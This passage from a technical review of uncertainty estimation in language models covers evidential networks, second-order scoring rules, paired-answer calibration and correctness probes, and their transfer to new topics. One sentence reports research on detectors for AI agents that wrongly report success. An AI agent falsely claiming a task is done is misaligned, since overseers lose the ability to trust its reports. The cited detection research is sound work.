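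The factor has to vary between inputs because ordinary training doesn't determine the overall level of the logits. With three options, logits of (20, 0, 0) and (0, −20, −20) give identical softmax probabilities, but with $a = 1$ and $b = 1$ the first set gives a concentration of 24.4 and the second gives 3.7. Scaling can't correct the second case because its largest logit is zero, which stays zero when multiplied by any factor. The method therefore depends partly on the model's logits lying in a suitable range.

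ETN learns from a labelled validation set. Its training target for each question is a Dirichlet distribution with a parameter of 10,000 for the right option and 1 for each other option. A penalty also keeps the scale factor close to a prior, which peaks at 100 for language models.

| Method | What a developer has to train | Further requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential deep learning | The network, from the start or by fine-tuning | A new loss and output layer |
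| Prior networks | The network, from the start or by fine-tuning | Out-of-distribution examples |
| DUQ and SNGP | The network, normally from the start | Distance-preserving features and a special output layer |
| DDU | The network, normally from the start | Spectral normalisation, then a density fitted to the features |
| Epinet | A small added network, with or without the base | Several draws of the random index |
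| IB-EDL | An adapter and a larger output layer | A penalty weight to tune |
| ETN | A module on top of a frozen model | Labelled validation questions, logits and the last hidden state |

The module consists of two three-layer networks with 512 hidden units. For a model with 4,096 features, it has about 4.7 million weights, roughly 0.06 percent of an 8-billion-parameter model. Chun and colleagues measured almost no increase in running time, because the 20 draws only rescale a few logits. But the module needs the logits and the last hidden state, which companies that offer closed models usually don't provide in full.

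Chun and colleagues tested ETN on RACE and OpenBookQA with Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters). They first fine-tuned the model on each training set and then froze it, so the test doesn't show how the module would work on a general-purpose assistant. Their main measure was the area under the precision–recall curve, which is hard to interpret here. ETN scored 0.972 on OpenBookQA, but the model answered 88.8 percent of the questions correctly, so even a random ranking would have scored about 0.888. Their AUROC results are more informative:

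| Task | Model trained further, top probability | ETN, top probability | ETN, second-order measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding wrong answers, RACE | 0.876 | 0.850 | 0.777 |
| Finding wrong answers, OpenBookQA | 0.819 | 0.832 | 0.736 |
| Separating MMLU from RACE | 0.870 | 0.876 | 0.814 |
| Separating MMLU from OpenBookQA | 0.835 | 0.871 | 0.853 |

The second-order measure is the concentration for detecting wrong answers and mutual information for detecting unfamiliar questions. The first column gives results for a model whose whole adapter Chun and colleagues trained further on the validation set with the ordinary loss. ETN was clearly better than that model at separating MMLU from OpenBookQA, but worse at finding wrong answers on RACE. Monte Carlo dropout with 20 passes was better than ETN at finding wrong answers on RACE (0.871) and about equal on OpenBookQA (0.830). The tables don't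 include the frozen model's own top probability, which takes no extra computation, so they don't show how much the module improved on it.

Other baselines may have performed worse than they could have. Laplace-LoRA's AUROC for finding wrong answers on OpenBookQA was 0.413, which means it tended to be more confident when it was wrong. IB-EDL, which Chun and colleagues also trained on the small validation set, lost several points of accuracy.

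In all four tasks, ETN's top probability was more useful than its second-order measure. The same was true for Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google. The module's benefit on these questions therefore seems to come mainly from adjusting the confidence for each input, which doesn't require a second-order distribution. Chun and colleagues acknowledge that the success of a single scale factor may reflect limitations in how evidential models learn. The size of the concentration depends heavily on the target of 10,000 and the prior's peak of 100, both of which the researchers chose.

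## Why epistemic uncertainty has no ground truth to train on

ETN's developers had to choose a target concentration because no dataset contains one. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) explains why datasets lack such targets by separating three levels of prediction.

| Level | Prediction | Coin example | What the data contain |
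|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | An outcome | Heads | The outcome itself |
| 1 | A first-order distribution | A 0.5 chance of heads | Outcomes drawn from the true distribution |
| 2 | A second-order distribution | Beta(2,2) | Nothing drawn from it |

At level 1, every toss is a draw from the true distribution, even though nobody observes the chance of heads directly. The share of heads approaches the true chance as tosses accumulate, and a proper scoring rule has its lowest expected loss when the prediction equals that chance. Estimating a level 2 distribution this way would require draws of the chance itself, such as 0.31, 0.62 and 0.48, all for coin A. Those draws can't exist because coin A has one fixed chance of heads. The Beta curve describes what someone knows about that number.

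How uncertain someone is also depends on what they assumed beforehand. Suppose a second observer thinks most coins are nearly fair and starts from a Beta(50,50) prior. After the same head and tail, this observer has a Beta(51,51) distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05, while the first observer's is 0.22. Both applied Bayes' rule correctly. More tosses would narrow down the chance of heads, but they wouldn't show which standard deviation had been right after two tosses. Bengs and colleagues add that a more flexible model has more epistemic uncertainty on the same data, because more of its possible settings fit.

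### Losses that favour certainty

Many evidential methods nevertheless train level 2 predictions on level 0 data. They take an ordinary loss $L_1$, such as the log loss, and average it over the reported second-order distribution $Q$:

$$L_2(Q, y) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim Q}\,[L_1(\theta, y)].$$

The usual losses are convex, which means that the average loss of several predictions is at least as high as the loss of their average (Jensen's inequality). Any spread in $Q$ therefore adds to the loss or leaves it unchanged. For four reports with a mean of 0.5, the loss on one toss is the same for heads and tails:

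| Report | Average log loss |
|---|---|
| Beta(1,1), the uniform prior | 1.000 |
| Beta(2,2) | 0.833 |
| Beta(101,101) | 0.696 |
| Certainty that the chance is 0.5 | 0.693 |

Beta(2,2) correctly describes the uncertainty about coin A, but the loss on any set of tosses is lowest for a report of complete certainty that the chance of heads equals the observed share of heads. After a single toss that lands heads, for example, the report with the lowest loss is certainty that the coin always lands heads.

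Bengs and colleagues set two requirements for a usable second-order loss. As the amount of data grows, the expected uncertainty of the prediction that minimizes the loss must never rise and must fall at some point, and that prediction must converge on the true probabilities. They proved that averaging a convex loss over the predicted distribution does not meet these requirements, because the prediction that minimizes it has no uncertainty at any sample size.

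Evidential methods counter this with a regulariser, often a KL penalty, with weight $\lambda$, for moving away from a uniform prior. In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) worked out the best report for a broad class of these losses. With the log loss, it is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters $1 + p_k/\lambda$, where $p_k$ is the true probability of class $k$ (or its observed share in a finite sample). The formula doesn't contain the sample size, so at $\lambda = 0.01$ the best report is Beta(51,51) for both the coin tossed twice and the coin tossed 200 times.

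Setting $\lambda$ to one divided by the number of tosses would give exactly the Bayesian answers, Beta(2,2) and Beta(101,101). But the developer would then be supplying the amount of evidence, which the network was supposed to estimate. For the same reason, Bengs and colleagues object to lowering $\lambda$ as the dataset grows. A single $\lambda$ also can't suit every input to a language model, because the training text may mention one fact thousands of times and another once.

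In 2022, Bengs and colleagues argued that, for regularised losses, a large $\lambda$ violates the convergence requirement and a small $\lambda$ violates the other requirement. Shen, Ryu and colleagues found that both proofs treat the entropy of a point mass as zero, when it is minus infinity. After correction, the claim about small values fails, but the claim about large values holds in a stronger form, because no fixed positive $\lambda$ lets the distribution narrow to a point.

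The 2022 simulation is also weaker evidence than it seems. With a fair coin and $\lambda = 0.1$, the entropy of the best report fell from 7.4 bits at 10 tosses to 1.6 bits at 100,000. Settings with the same ratio of tosses to $\lambda$ gave nearly the same entropy, which suggests that the program counted the penalty once for the whole dataset, like a prior. The methods being criticized apply the penalty to every training example.

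### One outcome reveals only the mean

These results left open whether some other loss might work. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) took up that question in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*. They consider a forecaster who holds a second-order distribution $Q$ and reports a distribution $R$, which may differ from $Q$. The forecaster's expected loss is

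$$S(R, Q) = \mathbb{E}_{p \sim Q}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\,[L(R, y)] = \sum_y \bar{p}_Q(y)\, L(R, y),$$

where $\bar{p}_Q(y)$ is the mean probability that $Q$ gives to outcome $y$. The two sides are equal because $L(R, y)$ doesn't contain $p$, so averaging over $p$ changes only how often each outcome is expected. The true belief $Q$ therefore enters the score only through its mean.

The distributions for the two coins, Beta(2,2) and Beta(101,101), both have a mean of 0.5. For both coins, the expected loss of any report is therefore half its loss on heads plus half its loss on tails, so the same report is best for both. A strictly proper second-order loss would need a different best report for each coin, so no loss that has finite expected values and compares a report with a single outcome can be strictly proper.

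The theorem for classification in the 2023 paper makes a broader claim. A loss is proper, but not strictly proper, if an honest report can tie with others but never does worse. The theorem says that a second-order loss can't even be proper if it meets either of these conditions:

- For every outcome, the loss is almost continuous in the report, and one report has a lower loss than another exactly when its mean gives that outcome a higher probability.
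- For some outcome $y$ and some reports $Q$ and $R$, $R$ has a lower loss on $y$ although its mean gives $y$ a lower probability. In addition, the sum of $L(R, y_k) - L(R, y)$ over the other outcomes $y_k$ is no larger than the same sum for $Q$.

With two outcomes, the second condition implies that $R$ has a lower loss than $Q$ for both, so a forecaster who believes $Q$ does better by reporting $R$. Regularised losses can cause this problem. For example, at $\lambda = 0.01$, Beta(51,51) has a lower loss than Beta(101,101) on both heads and tails.

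The first condition is too broad as stated. When there are two outcomes, the squared error of the reported mean meets it, but this loss is still proper because no report has a lower expected loss than the honest one. It isn't strictly proper, because all reports with the same mean have the same expected loss. The equal-means argument doesn't depend on this condition, and it is enough to show that the correct width can't be learned from single outcomes.

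The same problem affects attempts to check a finished model. *Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes epistemic calibration for predictions with two classes. A model is calibrated in this sense if, among all inputs for which it reports the same second-order distribution, the observed frequency equals the distribution's mean. Hoarau shows that this is equivalent to requiring that the mean squared difference between probabilities drawn from the distribution and the observed frequency equal the distribution's variance.

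But that mean squared difference is always the variance plus the squared gap between the frequency and the mean. The condition therefore holds whenever the gap is zero, whatever the variance is. A model that reported Beta(101,101) for coins like A and Beta(2,2) for coins like B would satisfy it if half the tosses in each group landed heads. Hoarau also proves that, in an epistemically calibrated model, the spread contains no information about the label beyond what the mean gives.

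### Tests of evidential networks

Simulations can test evidential networks against a substitute for the missing ground truth. In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) propose a reference distribution based on retraining. They draw many training sets of the same size from a known source, train an ordinary network on each, and record how the predictions for a given input vary across the networks. An evidential network trained on one of these sets should predict about the same spread.

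This reference is reasonable, but others are possible. Two tosses of a fair coin give a share of heads of 0, 0.5 or 1, and the reference is the standard deviation of that share, 0.35. The Bayesian answer, Beta(2,2), has a standard deviation of 0.22. At 200 tosses, both are about 0.035. Jürgens and colleagues say that their reference isn't necessarily the true epistemic uncertainty, because it depends on the network, the loss and the optimiser.

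Their classification experiment used one input $x$ between 0 and 0.5 and two classes, one of which had a true probability of $0.5 + 0.4 \sin(2\pi x)$. They trained small networks on 100, 500 or 1,000 examples and built the reference from 100 retrained networks. An evidential network with the averaged loss and no regulariser predicted almost no uncertainty. Adding a regulariser widened the network's distribution, which still differed substantially from the reference, especially for $x$ outside the training range. Changing $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.5 didn't remove the difference.

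Some evidential methods apply the loss to the mean prediction instead of averaging the loss over the distribution. This loss doesn't favour certainty, but it doesn't determine the concentration either, because Beta(2,2) and Beta(101,101) have the same mean and so the same loss. Jürgens and colleagues trained these networks 40 times on the same 1,000 examples, changing only the random starting weights, and the predicted parameters varied widely. A regulariser reduced the variation by setting what they call an "uncertainty budget", which limits the total uncertainty across the training examples.

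Shen, Ryu and colleagues tested the prediction that evidential uncertainty doesn't shrink with more data. They trained several evidential methods on samples of different sizes and measured mutual information on a separate test set. With more data, accuracy improved but mutual information stayed almost constant. The estimate of aleatoric uncertainty changed with $\lambda$, although aleatoric uncertainty should depend only on the data source.

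Evidential networks can still help detect unfamiliar inputs, because detection only requires ranking the inputs. In tests on CIFAR-10 with four sets of unfamiliar images, smaller values of $\lambda$ always improved detection. Shen, Ryu and colleagues conclude that training makes the concentration high on familiar images, and that it tends to be lower on others. They compare evidential networks to an existing kind of out-of-distribution detector that scores an input by the overall size of its exponentiated logits. On this reading, a concentration of 600 can help rank one image above another, but it doesn't mean that the network has seen the equivalent of 600 examples.

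### Training a language model on counts

*Supervised Evidential Learning in Next-Token Prediction* (Wang, 2026) applies the argument to language models. If a model reports a Dirichlet distribution with mean $m$ and concentration $S$, the probability of the next token $y$ is $m_y$, whatever $S$ is. With the mean fixed, one observed token therefore carries zero Fisher information about $S$.

Repeated contexts don't solve the problem, because an ordinary training loss adds up the losses at each occurrence. If one context occurs 2 times and another 2,000 times, and the same tokens follow both in the same proportions, their total losses differ only by a constant factor, so the same report minimizes both. In a real network, frequency could still affect the concentration indirectly, for instance because common contexts receive more updates.

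Wang's remedy is to use the count as a label. The method gives the concentration its own output, so it can change without altering the predicted probabilities. A second loss then trains the concentration on a target:

$$S^* = S_0 + n(x), \qquad L_{\text{count}} = \big(\log S - \log S^*\big)^2.$$

Here $n(x)$ is the number of times context $x$ occurs in the training text, and $S_0$ is a small constant. The main experiment used a two-layer transformer that predicts each character from the previous eight. Wang trained separate models on *Moby-Dick* (about 1 million characters of training text) and *Emma* (about 700,000). The count loss used only 80 percent of the distinct contexts.

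On *Moby-Dick*, the concentration separated eight-character strings absent from the training text from those present in it, with an AUROC of 0.759. The entropy of the predicted next character had an AUROC of 0.493, no better than guessing. The results on *Emma* were almost the same. The added output has only 65 parameters, but a program that searches the training text directly makes no mistakes on this task.

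The concentration didn't help identify wrong predictions. Wang ranked the test predictions from most to least certain and averaged the error rate over every possible cutoff, so a lower score is better. Ranking by entropy scored 0.306, compared with 0.534 for concentration. When Wang combined the two and chose their weights on validation data, the weight for concentration was zero.

Much of this failure occurs because a string's familiarity does not determine how hard its next letter is to predict. Fifty-six percent of the errors followed strings that had occurred in training. A common string such as "of the m" has many possible next letters, while a string that never occurred may have an obvious next letter.

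The model also doesn't seem to store a count for each string. Wang added eight more copies of 150 passages to the training text and trained the model again. For strings that had occurred once, the target $\log S^*$ rose by 0.82, but the model's output rose by only 0.016, even where the count loss had included the new labels. With random strings, which have no typical spelling patterns, the model couldn't detect unseen contexts at all. Wang concludes that the concentration probably reflects how common strings of a similar form are.

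These experiments used a very small character-level model and two novels, so they don't show how the method would work on a large language model. Search indexes can count exact phrases in trillions of tokens, so the labels are available in principle. But the number of times a phrase appears doesn't measure the amount of evidence for a fact. A model may have learned the age of a village church from ten differently worded sentences, none of which has to match the wording of the user's question.

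### What a prior can supply

Second-order distributions are still possible without a suitable loss, but Bengs and colleagues conclude in both papers that learning them requires a Bayesian approach with a prior, as in a Bayesian neural network.

A single deterministic model can also learn from such a method. Shen, Ryu and colleagues note that the 2023 result covers losses that compare a report with an outcome. If a developer first trains several models, their predictions form a target distribution, which a single network can learn to reproduce using a KL loss. Shen, Ryu and colleagues train each model on a different random part of the data. The resulting network was among the best at detecting unfamiliar images and withholding doubtful predictions, and its epistemic uncertainty shrank with more data. This approach moves the extra computation from prediction to training.

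In both cases, the accuracy of the width depends on the assumptions behind it. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, trained an ensemble and a Gaussian process on a large sample from a curve with both slow and rapid changes. Both methods missed the rapid changes but still gave low uncertainty estimates. The ensemble's members agreed because they shared a limitation, and more data of the same kind would not have revealed it.

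### Two independent answers to each question

Richer data can replace some of these assumptions. Suppose a language model assigns a probability of 0.5 to each option in two large groups of two-option questions, one like the earlier question about the chambers of Congress and the other like the one about the village churches. If experts answer each question once, they choose the first option half of the time in both groups.

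The difference appears when two experts answer each question independently. On the church questions they always agree, because both know the answer. On the Congress questions they agree only half of the time, assuming each picks a chamber at random. If $p$ is the true probability that an expert gives the first option, both experts give it with probability $p^2$. Averaged over the group, this yields

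$$P(\text{both first}) = \mathbb{E}[p^2] = \mathbb{E}[p]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(p).$$

Subtracting the square of the single-answer frequency gives the variance of the true probabilities. In all four groups below, the first option accounts for half of the single answers.

| True probabilities in the group | Both first | Both second | One of each | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for every question | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |
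| 0 for half, 1 for half | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 for half, 0.9 for half | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 0 for 32%, 0.5 for 36%, 1 for 32% | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

Two answers per question therefore identify the mean and variance of the true probabilities across questions that the model treats alike. This variance counts as epistemic uncertainty because a better model could tell the questions apart and remove it. Pairs don't reveal the true probability for any one question or the full shape of the distribution. The last two groups produce the same pairs in the same proportions, although their average entropies are 0.47 and 0.36 bits. Because both groups are symmetrical, a third answer wouldn't separate them. A fourth would, since all four answers would be the first option in 32.8 percent of cases in one group and 34.3 percent in the other.

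Johnson and colleagues turned this into a training method. Their model predicts the first answer, then predicts the second after seeing the first. If the model already knows the true probabilities, the first answer doesn't help. Otherwise it should change the second prediction. The estimated variance for an answer $y$ is

$$V(y) = p_1(y)\,\big(p_2(y \mid y) - p_1(y)\big),$$

where $p_1$ is the first prediction and $p_2(y \mid y)$ is the second prediction after a first answer of $y$. In the third group above, a first answer of "first option" should raise the probability of the same answer from 0.5 to 0.82, which gives 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.16.

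They proved that a model has the correct means and covariances for its groups exactly when its predictions of pairs are calibrated. An ordinary log loss on pairs can therefore train the estimate. If a calibrated model gives a set of coins a 0.5 chance of heads, with a variance of at most 0.0005, at least 95 percent of those coins have a true chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.6.

Johnson and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs that more than 50 people labelled independently. So many labels give a good estimate of the true probabilities, so the researchers could compare each method's reported variance with its actual squared error. In a harder version of the task, they added classes and scrambled the centre of each image.

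| Method | Reported variance | Actual squared error | Reported, harder task | Actual, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| SNGP | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Epinet | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.087 | 0.163 |
| Pairs, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pairs, SNGP | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

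The other methods also received both labels during training, but as separate examples, so the improvement comes from keeping the two labels together. The ensemble's error nearly tripled on the harder task, but its reported variance didn't change. These tests used images similar to the training data, so they don't show how the method handles unfamiliar ones.

The team also trained a small language model with 19 million parameters to make true statements about the digits of π. Many statements are true of each digit, so a low probability may mean only that there are other ways to answer. They therefore divided the probability of a statement by its probability after the model had seen it as a first answer. If the probability of "That is 7" rises from 0.05 to 0.5, the ratio is 0.1, which suggests that the model doesn't know the digit. If it stays at 0.05, the ratio is 1.

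For a calibrated model, the share of false statements is at most one minus the average ratio. The results mostly stayed within this limit, and filtering by the ratio worked at least as well as filtering by sequence probability or by grouping sampled answers by meaning. But the ratio sometimes exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and in rare cases reached 10,000 or more. Calibration over pairs of whole sentences is hard to achieve even in this artificial setting.

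More answers per question give more information about the distribution. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) defines a predictor as higher-order calibrated if each second-order distribution it predicts matches the mix of true probabilities among the inputs for which it predicts that distribution. The predictor's aleatoric uncertainty is then correct on average over those inputs, and its epistemic uncertainty measures how much their true probabilities differ.

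They proved that $k$ independent answers per input give good estimates of the first $k$ moments of this mix. Two answers are therefore enough for a split based on squared error, while one based on entropy may need more. Developers can add the method to a finished model by grouping inputs with the same prediction and learning the mix within each group. But the number of examples required grows with the number of possible answers raised to the power $k$. Four possible answers and $k = 5$ give 1,024 combinations, and free text has far more.

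The answers must also be independent. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025), which applies the pair method to numerical predictions, proves that using one answer twice yields only total uncertainty. In the Congress example, copied answers would always agree, and the formula would wrongly give a variance of 0.25. Web pages often copy from one another, so two pages with the same answer may count as only one observation. Some outcomes can't be repeated at all. Ahdritz and colleagues give the example of a health outcome that occurs once per patient.

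A second answer also doesn't help when every question has one settled answer, because the experts always agree. Every true probability is then 0 or 1, and the variance of these probabilities is $\mu(1 - \mu)$, where $\mu$ is their mean. A calibrated first-order probability already determines this variance, which is 0.09 for a probability of 0.9 and 0.25 for one of 0.5. Most multiple-choice tests of language models consist of such questions, which may help explain why ETN's top probability identified wrong answers better than its concentration did.

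## Predictors trained on whether the answer was correct

Nobody can observe how uncertain a language model ought to be, but people can often check whether its answer was right. The most common way around the missing label is therefore to collect many of the model's answers, grade each one right or wrong, and train a secondary predictor on the grades. For a question $x$ and an answer $a$ with grade $c$ (1 for right, 0 for wrong), the predictor estimates

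$$g(x, a) \approx P(c = 1 \mid x, a).$$

This is a first-order probability, so an ordinary log loss on the grades can teach the predictor the right value.

The drawback is that this number combines ignorance with ambiguity. If a question asks for a chamber of the US Congress and the answer key lists only the Senate, a model that names either chamber at random scores 50 percent. It also scores 50 percent when it guesses which of two villages has the older church. A well-trained predictor that sees only the questions gives 0.5 in both cases. Adding the House to the key would raise the first number to 1 and leave the second at 0.5, so the estimate depends partly on how the key treats ambiguous questions.

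When a model samples its answers, the grade also depends partly on chance. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) point out in *No Answer Needed* that no predictor can then foresee every grade from the question alone. Once the answer exists, its grade is fixed, and any remaining uncertainty comes from the predictor's limited information or computation, as Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Binary Rewards*.

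### From sampled answers to a probability

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) defined two versions of the task. P(True) is the probability that a given answer is correct. P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly. The researchers usually estimated P(IK) with a small classifier on top of the language model, and its reference value was the share of correct answers among many random samples. If six of ten samples are right, P(IK) should be 0.6, while P(True) should be close to 1 for those six answers and close to 0 for the other four. P(IK) can help decide whether to pass a question to a stronger model, but only P(True) can help choose between drafts.

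Kapoor and colleagues later worked out a full procedure for open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters:

1. **Sample.** The base model answers about 20,000 questions from 16 existing datasets.
2. **Grade.** A stronger language model compares each answer with the reference answer.
3. **Choose the inputs.** The predictor receives the question and the proposed answer, either as text or as the base model's hidden states after reading both.
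4. **Fit.** Either a small network learns to predict the grade from frozen hidden states, or a LoRA adapter also changes those states. In the best version, the adapted model reads a question about whether the answer is correct and picks one of two tokens for yes and no.
5. **Calibrate.** Temperature scaling uses 2,000 graded examples kept out of training.
6. **Test.** The predictor scores answers on subjects and formats that were rare or absent in training.

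Training on about 1,000 graded examples was enough to beat simpler methods, such as asking the model for its confidence, and worked almost as well as training on 20,000. Frozen hidden states worked adequately for multiple-choice questions, but good results on open-ended answers required the adapter.

Kapoor and colleagues also trained the adapter with a penalty that grows as the tuned model's predictions move away from the base model's. The penalty lowered the mean calibration error (ECE) over six models from 29.9 percent to 10.8 percent. The AUROC hardly changed (70.2 percent without the penalty and 71.6 percent with it), so the penalty mainly corrected the size of the probabilities rather than their order.

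A small calculation suggests why. If the base model gives a probability of 0.7, the KL divergence from that prediction is 0.15 nats when the tuned model gives 0.9 and 0.78 nats when it gives 0.99. Moving from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the log loss on a right answer by only 0.10 nats, so with equal weight on both terms, the extra confidence raises the total loss.

Other predictors use less information. Ulmer (2024), in *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing*, used only the text of the question and answer, which makes the method suitable for closed models. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used a single hidden state from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any code. A linear probe on that state predicted whether the code would pass its tests, with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone.

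The calibration in step 5 applies only to the mix of questions used for it, as Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) stress in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*. If a model is right on 90 percent of history questions and 50 percent of law questions, a constant confidence of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated on an equal mix of the two, but it is 20 percentage points too high for a lawyer who asks only law questions.

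### Where grading fails

Grading is most reliable when a program can compare numbers or run tests on code. For free text, researchers usually give a language model the reference answer and ask whether the response matches. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) graded responses averaging 198 tokens this way in *Generalized Correctness Models*. A response that long can reach the right conclusion through a false statement and still be graded as correct.

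A single grade is less meaningful for longer texts. Neither "right" nor "wrong" describes a biography with nine true statements and one false one well. Grading each statement separately would help, but every statement would need its own reference. A binary grade also doesn't reflect the size of an error. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that wrong birth years with high predicted correctness were often off by only a year or a few years, yet they receive the same grade as a year that is off by a century.

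Contested questions have no agreed correct answer. If someone asks whether a past government's economic policy succeeded, the grade given to an answer reflects the grader's opinion, and a predictor trained on such grades learns to forecast that opinion.

A grading model without a reference answer may also share the mistakes of the model it grades. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, both accept the same false claim at the rate

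$$p_1 p_2 + \rho \sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Suppose each model accepts 25 percent of false claims and the correlation is 0.25, about what Gorbett and colleagues found for model outputs. The two models then accept the same 10.9 percent of false claims. The second model therefore accepts 44 percent of the false claims that the first one accepts, compared with 25 percent of all false claims. A grader's overall accuracy can thus make its labels look more reliable than they are.

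In tests on 15 open models, up to 37 percent of the claims that two models both accepted were false, even after a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes. Choosing models from different families helped little. When Gorbett and colleagues used a probe to read the verdicts from the models' internal activations, pairing across families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With a second type of probe, shared acceptance rose slightly. The models in these tests judged fixed claims, and the researchers expect that errors may correlate more when one model judges text that another has written.

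This kind of mistake is especially harmful to a correctness predictor. If both models share a misconception, it is labeled correct in the training data, and more data of the same kind would only make the predictor more confident in it. Kapoor and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues largely avoided the problem by giving their graders the reference answers.

### Transfer to new topics

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested how well a very simple probe generalizes. They averaged a model's hidden states separately over the trivia questions it answered correctly and those it answered wrongly, then used the difference between the two averages as a direction. A new question's score is the position of its hidden state along that direction. As few as 160 graded questions gave robust results. For comparison, they trained a classifier on a separate OpenAI model's embeddings of the question text. The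 table shows the AUROC of both methods after training on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions.

| Test questions | Llama 3.3 70B, probe | Llama 3.3 70B, embeddings | Mistral 7B, probe | Mistral 7B, embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.826 | 0.759 | 0.796 | 0.846 |
| Birth years | 0.708 | 0.583 | 0.760 | 0.673 |
| Countries of cities | 0.880 | 0.672 | 0.880 | 0.710 |
| Simple sums | 0.835 | 0.449 | 0.782 | 0.493 |
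| Olympic medals | 0.770 | 0.568 | 0.645 | 0.638 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.499 | 0.573 | 0.579 | 0.559 |

The probe transferred well to other factual questions and even to simple sums, but it performed close to chance on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems. A hidden state from before the first step may contain little information about mistakes the model will make later.

Probes for code can also fail on new kinds of tasks. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, asked two coding models whether their own programs were correct, then trained probes to predict whether those verdicts were right. On new problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of algorithm puzzles, the probes had AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.83. On BigCodeBench, where the tasks rely on software libraries, both fell to 0.48. Changing the programming language had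 a smaller effect, lowering the average from about 0.77 to 0.67. For one model, a probe restricted to the part of the hidden state that controls the verdict fell only to 0.73, but this advantage didn't hold for the other model.

Probes for whether the program itself was correct transferred better between the benchmarks, but largely because they detected which problems were hard. Detecting difficulty alone can produce a high AUROC. Suppose a model solves an easy problem in nine of ten attempts and a hard one in one of ten. A predictor that gives every attempt at the easy problem the same high score, and every attempt at the hard one the same low score, has an AUROC of 0.90, even though it can't distinguish correct from incorrect attempts at either problem.

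Campos and colleagues therefore also compared right and wrong programs for the same problem. After a change of language, the AUROC was 0.58 to 0.64 on this test, compared with 0.67 to 0.81 when they pooled all the problems. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that run the same layers repeatedly and found a different pattern. Early in the reasoning, hidden states added little across questions once the baseline included question difficulty, but they still helped separate two answers to the same question.

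Predictors can transfer better to a new model than to a new topic. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) trained detectors to identify when AI agents wrongly report success. Their AUROC was about 0.90 on agents built from models that were not in the training data, but only 0.66 to 0.69 when the task changed between airline and retail customer service. The detectors had relied partly on vocabulary specific to each business.

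Good transfer also doesn't prove that a probe measures correctness. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) had a model check its answers, then compared the wrong answers it accepted with the right answers it rejected. A probe for correctness should score the right answers higher. Lu trained probes on correctness labels from mathematics or film questions and tested them on the other subject, and the wrong answers scored higher in all eight comparisons. Lu chose cases in which the model was confident in its verdict, so the results don't show how often such conflicts occur in normal use. They do suggest that what a probe carries over to new topics may be the model's opinion of its answer, which is least useful when the model is confidently wrong.

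### Predicting another model's errors

Kadavath and colleagues' results suggested that a model predicts the correctness of its own answers better than other models do. But Kapoor and colleagues found that a predictor built on Mistral 7B ranked LLaMA-2 7B's answers better than a predictor built on LLaMA-2 itself.

Xiao and colleagues tested the idea with larger models. Llama3-70B learned to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly, and its predictions were right 77.6 percent of the time. Qwen2.5-72B reached 78.2 percent on the same task. When the predictors could also see the answer, Qwen judged both models' answers more accurately than Llama did, probably because it knew more of the correct answers.

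They then trained one 8-billion-parameter predictor on the graded answers of eight models. On Phi-3-mini, whose answers were not in its training data, the predictor had an AUROC of 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's answers. Outsiders can therefore use the method on a closed model, because they can grade its answers without access to its hidden states.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Masked by Consensus* that such comparisons can hide self-knowledge. The models they studied succeeded or failed together on about 80 percent of factual questions and 75 percent of mathematics questions, so a probe that predicts one model's success will usually be right about another model too. The researchers trained probes on all questions but tested them only on those where one model was right and the other wrong. For factual questions, probes on a model's own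 hidden states predicted its success better than probes on another model's hidden states in all nine comparisons, by about 5 percent. For mathematics questions, they had no advantage.

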